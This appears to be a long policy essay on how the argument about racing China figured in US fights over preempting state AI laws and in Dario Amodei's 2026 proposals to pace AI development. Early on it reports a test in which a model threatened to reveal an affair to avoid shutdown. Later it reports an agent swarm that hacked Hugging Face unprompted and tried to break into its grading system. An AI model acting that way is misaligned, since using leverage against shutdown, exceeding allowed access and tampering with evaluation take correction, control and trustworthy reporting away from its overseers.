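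Someone who expects powerful AI soon has more reason to worry about China, but also more reason to worry about a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, because it would cover the entire period in which the most dangerous systems are likely to appear. Supporters of the moratorium could use Amodei's reasoning about China only by leaving out his reasoning about the moratorium.

As an example of the danger, Amodei described a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal an affair to avoid being shut down. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarises his alternative to the freeze as transparency rules. He wanted Congress to make developers publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them, and was willing to let that standard replace state laws. He opposed blocking the states while the federal government did nothing, which he called "the worst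 of both worlds".

Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark took this position to Congress on June 25, at a hearing of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Clark said America had to win the race to build powerful AI but also make it safe. He expected transformative systems by the end of 2026 and wanted a federal solution before then. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official who handles government affairs for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, testified with him. Beall distinguished the contest with China for markets and military strength from a race to superintelligence, which he feared could end with nobody in control.

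Both men were speaking to people who already believed in the race, and they used that belief to ask for rules. This is a sensible way to persuade a China hawk, but it also confirms the premise Cruz was using. A listener can accept that premise and ignore the request for rules, much as the congressional commission left out Aschenbrenner's conditions.

Beall was blunter about the moratorium itself, telling The Texas Tribune that if Washington did nothing and stopped the states from acting, it would be choosing to "prioritize innovation over everything else". He compared this to free trade agreements, which had also promised growth and had "consequences for the American people".

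Other safety-aligned groups mostly left China out of their arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, lobbied Congress about states' rights and consumer protection, and argued that new problems with jobs or online safety would come up over ten years. The Alliance for Secure AI planned advertisements on Fox News's streaming service and Newsmax to remind conservatives that their own politicians feared superhuman AI "going rogue". It planned to quote Cruz, among others.

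Among senior officials, Vice President JD Vance came closest to combining the safety argument with the race argument. In an interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times, published the day before the House vote, Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, a race with China leads an American company to press on with an AI that it has good reason to distrust. In one of the scenario's two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone.

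Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Vance, a senior official, cited a safety-aligned source, *AI 2027*, while making the race argument. But *AI 2027* warns about racing, and Vance did not say that his view of China came from it. He was also talking about a national pause, not state laws, and a disclosure law like California's would not make an American company pause.

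### From Congress to the White House

Three weeks after the Senate vote, on July 23, the administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. It opens by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it supports faster data centre construction and tighter enforcement of chip controls. It is milder on state laws than the moratorium. Under the plan, federal agencies should avoid sending AI funding to states with burdensome rules but should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

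The plan cites neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei, but it includes several measures that safety researchers had asked for, such as research into how AI systems work internally and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks. The administration wanted to win the race, but it evidently didn't think that all safety work would slow it down.

By November, Trump wanted Congress to try again. In a social media post on November 18, he demanded a single federal standard and warned that without one "China will easily catch us in the AI race". House leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which describes America as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and says its companies must be free of "cumbersome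 regulation" to win.

Because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain leftover broadband money, and called for a legislative proposal that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. The White House seems to have included that exception in response to objections in the Senate.

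Three days before signing the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. Scott Alexander estimates that direct sales of advanced chips would reduce America's advantage in computing power far more than state safety laws would. A government that cared only about keeping its lead over China would have been far more careful with the chips than with the laws. Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, it is hard to see how California's reporting requirements could threaten the lead if selling H200s doesn't.

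The administration opposed Republican state bills too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored a bill on frontier AI in 2026. The White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ran for the state Senate and unseated an incumbent.

### Leading the Future

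The industry also tried to influence who was elected to make the laws. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments and supports candidates who favour a single national policy on AI.

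In November the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its leaders described the act as one of the state laws that would slow America down and help China win the race for AI leadership. They did not explain how the act's safety plans and incident reports would help China.

The campaign probably didn't get its argument about China from safety authors. Andreessen had already made it in 2023, in the same essay in which he dismissed their fears. David Sacks was dismissive too. In October 2025, while he was still Trump's chief adviser on AI, he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it, and blamed the company for the spread of state laws. People this hostile to the safety movement may have read its essays on China, but they had their own reasons for wanting few rules, and their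 version of the argument predated those essays.

Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group opposes preemption unless Congress passes strong federal rules, and wants strict chip controls to protect America's lead. Both sides were now paying for campaigns that promised to keep America ahead of China.

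### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for legislation that would replace state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the framework's seven priorities, which include "Ensuring American AI Dominance". But the House bill that followed was more demanding than the White House had wanted.

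Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On June 4 they released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It ran to 269 pages, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use AI and what companies sell. In return, the federal government would oversee the most powerful systems.

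The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork" of state laws. Trahan said that AI's threats to security, safety and jobs were "here and growing by the day" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). She wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and its hacking ability had moved her to support the bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

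Trahan's explanation is the clearest sign in this campaign that a safety-aligned source changed a sponsor's position. Anthropic's account of what its own model could do, which did not mention China, persuaded Trahan, a Democrat, to accept some preemption because she wanted federal rules urgently. Amodei had proposed roughly this exchange a year earlier.

Four days after the draft came out, Sacks, who had left the White House, warned that America could lose its AI lead over China through overregulation. He put that lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). His estimate is at the high end of others from 2026, which run from about three months to seven, depending on the task. If Sacks is right, America could be delayed somewhat longer than those estimates suggest and still be ahead.

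Sacks was also warning about federal regulation. In 2025, supporters of preemption had mostly complained that fifty sets of state rules would help China. A single federal law would solve that problem, so anyone who still objects that regulation would help China must think the rules themselves are too burdensome. That view is coherent, but it needs evidence of how burdensome each rule is, which a count of state bills doesn't provide.

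Many people thought the draft gave up too much. On June 16, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption (Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026)). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was milder but also wanted states to keep the lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI opposed passing the draft as written but thought narrower preemption combined with stronger federal powers would be a good deal.

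The sponsors moved in that direction on July 23, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require audits and incident reports, and create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and fine violators up to $10 million a day. Developers could challenge a restriction in court. In a statement quoted by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

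In November Trahan went further and changed the bill to "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 24. Successive proposals overrode less and less state law, and from 2026 they also included federal rules in exchange.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal safety rules in return |
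|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Many AI laws, for five years, in states that took the federal money | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Oversight of the most powerful models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for catastrophic risk | Audits, incident reports and power to restrict a model |
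| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Largely the same, though the full text is unpublished |

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would give the industry much less than it wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of state laws they have now. It would to some extent, although a company could often comply everywhere by following the strictest state's law.

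CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, has argued for overriding state AI laws partly on budget grounds. In November 2025 its chief economist estimated that doing so would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which about one in nine became law.

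By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden any state AI law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee and would expire with the current Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, could pass a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic framework would probably replace Trahan's deal with Obernolte if Democrats won the House.

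### What the public thinks

The available polling suggests that most Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow AI down, so the China argument may not win politicians many votes. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt that wants America to stay ahead of China. Given a choice, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

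The margin is very large, but the choice did not mention China. Some people who would accept slower progress might change their minds if told that China would take the lead. "Rules for AI safety and data security" also sounds more appealing than most actual laws, and it includes protection for personal data, which is popular for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

An experiment can separate the effect of the argument from what people already believe. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, ran one on a closely related subject in June 2018 with 2,000 American adults recruited by the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to read a nationalist message about the need to stay ahead of China in AI, a message about the dangers of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or none of these.

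Zhang and Dafoe then asked how strongly people agreed that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. People tended to agree with both. The nationalist message barely changed their answers, but the warning about an arms race made them less keen on military investment.

This is weak evidence against the view that the China argument will move public opinion. Zhang and Dafoe asked about military spending and cooperation, not safety laws, more than four years before ChatGPT. China's AI was also much less well known than it became after DeepSeek's success in 2025. A better test would be to describe a law like SB 53 to all respondents, tell a random half that it might help China catch up, and compare support between the two halves. Adding a third group that heard both the China argument and the law's estimated cost would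 show whether the argument still affects support after a reply.

Even that experiment would show little about legislators. They often hear the China argument repeatedly, from donors and officials and in intelligence briefings, and they may believe it whatever their voters think. They can also ignore public opinion on a subject that few people vote on, and Smith notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the 2026 campaign. A fund with $100 million can make legislators fear losing their seats without changing voters' minds about AI, because it can pay for advertisements on other subjects.

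## Amodei's proposal to slow AI development and the China reply, autumn 2026

Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026, when Congress still hadn't passed a federal AI safety law. He had argued for two years that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI, but he now wanted their AI companies to slow down. Within two days, President Trump said that only China was happy about efforts like Amodei's.

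In January Amodei had ruled out slowing AI substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on regardless. Puel (2026) calls the new position a reversal in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, a translation with commentary for the French journal Le Grand Continent. The reversal was only partial, since Amodei still thought America had to stay ahead.

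### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked, and had tried to break into the system that graded their performance. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the entire internet.

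Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compared studying their dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He wrote that an extra year or two of this research, before models become critically powerful, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

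By "pacing" he meant slowing the improvement of AI enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. The evaluators check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
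- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they let AI improve unchecked.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step needs the government's help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

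According to Puel, no AI laboratory had previously promised to act without waiting for the others, but Anthropic's promise was modest. That seems right. Evaluators may discover that a company is being reckless, but letting them in doesn't slow it down. They matter more for the second step, because no company will accept a limit on its own progress unless it can check whether its competitors are obeying theirs.

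### How far the lead would stretch

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei wrote that developers in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, China could pull ahead. He expected Chinese developers to take risks that American ones were avoiding. If nothing went wrong, he thought, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

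To protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". A few days earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). Here a safety advocate was citing an official for the race argument, whereas the usual question is whether officials took it from safety advocates. Amodei had believed the argument for years and can't have learned it from Bessent, so he probably cited Bessent to win over the administration.

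Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but estimates of America's lead in late 2026 range from about three to seven months. If American companies used up a six-month lead, they would gain six months and then be level with China. Amodei also wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice America's lead, which can't be true if the slowdown uses up that lead.

Amodei's two statements are consistent only if chip controls or an agreement also slow China. If controls made Chinese developers a third slower, American companies could take six extra months in every eighteen without losing any of their lead. If the American companies also gave up a six-month lead, they would gain a full year over the same period. The plan can therefore produce the time Amodei wants, but it needs very effective controls, and the best Chinese models have stayed close despite several years of them.

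One point in Amodei's favour is that Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, so if the Americans slowed down, the Chinese probably would too, at least a little.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the ChinAI newsletter's reply to Anthropic's May paper on 2028, objects to the assumption that a short period will decide everything. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but the May paper moved the decisive moment to 2028. If the date keeps moving, American companies might use up a lead of a few months before the dangerous period begins. The objection has been somewhat weaker since progress sped up in the summer.

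### Support from his competitors

Elon Musk answered within hours that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Two days later, Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

Altman endorsed Amodei's proposal and added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Sixteen months earlier he had told the Senate that European-style approval of AI in advance "would be disastrous", and OpenAI had asked for protection from state safety laws partly because of competition with China. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can pace itself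 without anyone's approval. But if competition with China can't justify recklessness, it is a poor reason to exempt companies from testing for catastrophic risks.

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. His former AI adviser David Sacks thought the companies instead wanted rules that would protect them from competitors, and he called the proposal "a regulatory capture".

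Sacks had some reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has a lot to gain if everyone agrees to slow down. Global Times reports that the essay appeared a day after news of the share sale, in which Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion. Self-interest explains Musk's support less easily. His company was behind Anthropic, and a general slowdown would help it catch up only if his company didn't slow down too.

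Karpf accepts that Amodei may be sincere but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern, because he wants governments to make the evaluators compulsory. Until they do, Anthropic decides which outsiders to admit and can reverse its decisions.

### The China argument, used against Amodei

Trump's first response, on September 13, was fairly mild. He acknowledged that AI needed some regulation, though he didn't say what kind, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

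The next day Trump was much angrier. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes social media posts in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also wrote of a conspiracy against AI and data centres, adding that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observes that Trump had made the safety debate starkly personal.

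Trump had softened by early November. He said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Taken literally, that condition is easier to meet than Amodei's. Amodei would never slow America by more than its lead, so if his plan worked as intended, China could at most catch up. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" which needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He seems to accept guardrails in principle but oppose most of the ways a government could impose them.

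Amodei had once accepted the argument that Trump was using. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he considered the objection that China would jump ahead if American legislation slowed American companies, and called it "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead. He suggested that if America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on making its AI safe, though he admitted that this approach might prove futile. Trump's version included the danger of falling behind but not the six months for safety. There is no sign that Trump got the argument from Amodei, since Trump and many others had been warning about China long before.

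Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, adds some detail to the president's case. He thinks a country can win in AI by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He argues that China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in six months. He reads Amodei as wanting every new model to have inspectors, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it onto their own computers, so American companies might have to give up on open-weight models while Chinese companies kept releasing them.

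That is a real drawback, and Amodei's chip controls would do little about models that China has already released. Leavy's other point is weaker. He calls slowing down "self-sabotage" because, he argues, the first country to reach superintelligence wins, but that is true only if the country can control it. Amodei wants the extra time because he isn't sure anyone can control superintelligence.

### Beijing's objection

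China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that America wanted "technological hegemony", although the American president denounced the essay at about the same time. Stan says the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back China's AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). People outside China had already made the same criticism. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, from the Western technology site The Decoder, criticized the essay Amodei published in June.

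Global Times quoted Chinese researchers who objected to the proposal. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to restrict its access to chips, computing power and models and to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Dian of Fudan University thought that audits and compliance rules would burden small companies and latecomers more than the leaders. Sacks, whom the newspaper quoted with approval, had made a similar argument.

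Trump objected to the plan's limits on development, which would slow American companies, while the Chinese researchers objected to its chip controls, which would slow Chinese ones. Someone who considers only one of these measures can easily conclude that the plan favors the other country.

Global Times also accused the companies of hypocrisy because they were still buying vast amounts of computing power and releasing new models. Its OpenAI example, the release of GPT-6 Astra, is weak because the release came before Amodei's essay. The newspaper makes a stronger point when it cites The Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. Amodei never promised that Anthropic would do so alone, but its continued pace makes it harder for Chinese officials to tell whether his proposal is sincere or merely convenient.

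### Whether hostile language prevents cooperation

Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, made a related criticism in a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He thought it unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He also worried that this language would make democracies less willing to deal with China, even if Amodei was right about the threat. He wanted the case for restraint to start from what both countries stood to lose.

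Falcucci doesn't name the study he mentions, but his description fits *The cost of dehumanization* (Ghosn and Bayram, 2025), which reports an experiment with 1,000 Americans recruited in late 2018. The participants read about a fictional senator who had come to support cooperating with Iran against ISIS. In one version, the senator had previously said that an apocalyptic cult ran Iran and that an agreement with it was like an agreement with the devil. In the other, he had said only that America should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances.

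The insults reduced support for cooperating with Iran. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support was 2.85 when a Republican senator had previously only refused to cooperate, and 2.45 when he had used the insults. The drop was much smaller for a Democratic senator.

This supports Falcucci less than he suggests. Ghosn and Bayram tested dehumanising language against ordinary hostility, and Amodei's remarks about China are much closer to ordinary hostility. The experiment also measured American opinion, whereas the third step depends on Chinese leaders as well.

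Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Katzke and Futerman that an overwhelming American lead might provoke Beijing to strike first, perhaps at Taiwan. He also accuses Amodei of warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey China. That is a little unfair, because Amodei considers both possibilities and thinks either would be dangerous. But Bauschard is right that Amodei doesn't explain how large a lead China would need to dominate others.

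### The second essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30. He still considered a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This time he outlined a federal law with five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of the models they release commercially.
2. They must submit to testing and auditing.
3. They must admit embedded evaluators.
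4. A speed limit must prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI takes over the work of building its successors.
5. Developers must pace the frontier, so that safety work keeps up with what their models can do.

The fourth principle goes beyond Amodei's June proposal, which covered only the release of models. The China argument applies most directly to this principle. Evaluators and audits might delay a company by days or weeks, while a limit on AI that builds AI would slow the process that Amodei holds responsible for the recent acceleration. If China's developers accepted no such limit, they could catch up quickly.

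*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply to this objection, which is that America has other ways to restrain China, must weigh the danger of losing its lead against the danger of unsafe AI, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asked for three bills to tighten chip controls. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants much more caution than Amodei does, agrees with all of this.

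Amodei also wanted any federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas, whereas in 2025 he had been willing to let a federal transparency standard replace state laws. He now added that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, by contrast, had asked for liability protection in its 2025 filing.

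Mowshowitz disagrees mainly with Anthropic's strategy. The company tries to lead the industry so that others will copy its safety practices, but by leading it also pushes them to build superintelligence faster. Amodei admits this tension, and also that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly. Mowshowitz doubts that the trade-off is worth it because he thinks Anthropic's practices are still far from good enough.

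### Does the plan hold together?

Amodei gives much the same answer to people who think he would hand China the lead and to people who think he is too hostile to China. He argues that a lead over China makes it possible to slow down, and that without one, each side would be too afraid of the other to take precautions.

Bessent made a stronger claim about the lead in May 2026, when he said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If he is right, Amodei's chip controls could help with the third step by giving China a reason to negotiate. But Bessent was not a neutral judge of his own government's bargaining position, and China could have its own reasons for wanting guardrails, since the Communist Party, like Washington, doesn't want to lose control of AI.

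Events in September are some evidence against Falcucci. On September 20, less than two weeks after saying that nothing else would matter, Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent kept chip controls out of the talks. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the system at the White House later that month, despite the language Bessent and the commerce ministry had used.

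An alert system is easy to agree on, though, because it doesn't slow anyone down. A limit on AI development would be a much bigger concession for China, especially while America was denying it chips to stay ahead. Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that the limit would make their disadvantage permanent. Amodei hasn't said whether he would relax the chip controls in return for a verifiable agreement, and it is hard to see what else America could offer that China would want as much.

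In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei has misjudged how much depends on China. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. He and his colleagues believe that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead could provide. They want America to pause AI research as soon as possible, to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, they would have America resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

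That fallback looks a lot like Amodei's plan. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. If it takes a year, America might barely have enough time, provided chip controls are effective and it uses most of its lead. If it takes five years, no lead that anyone expects would be long enough, and the third step, which Amodei discusses least in his second essay, becomes the most important.

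Lifland's plan also has a timing problem. Amodei had cited the Cold War Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as an example of cooperation between enemies, and the first round took two and a half years. If America paused completely with a six-month lead, China would catch up long before talks of that length ended, unless it paused too. America could resume sooner, but a pause that both sides expect to end in a few months is a weak sign that America is serious.

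Amodei's plan is consistent as a way to gain several months, or perhaps a year if the controls work well. Anything longer requires China's agreement, which the controls make harder to get. He seems aware of this. The day after the first essay came out, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

### What had changed by December

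Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to Amodei, a White House document called the Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps across the industry, which was surprising given what Trump had said in September. Anthropic had also taken what Amodei called first steps towards following his five principles voluntarily, and hoped to make them more formal over time. No federal law required companies to follow the principles or limited how fast they could use AI to build better AI.

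The governments had made slightly more progress than the September quarrel suggested. On November 10, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent described a new dialogue with China on "superintelligence", the administration's preferred term. The dialogue included the channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When he and Xi agreed on the channel, Trump had also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

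Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China already required a security assessment before a company could offer a chatbot to the public, while the United States had no federal law requiring one.
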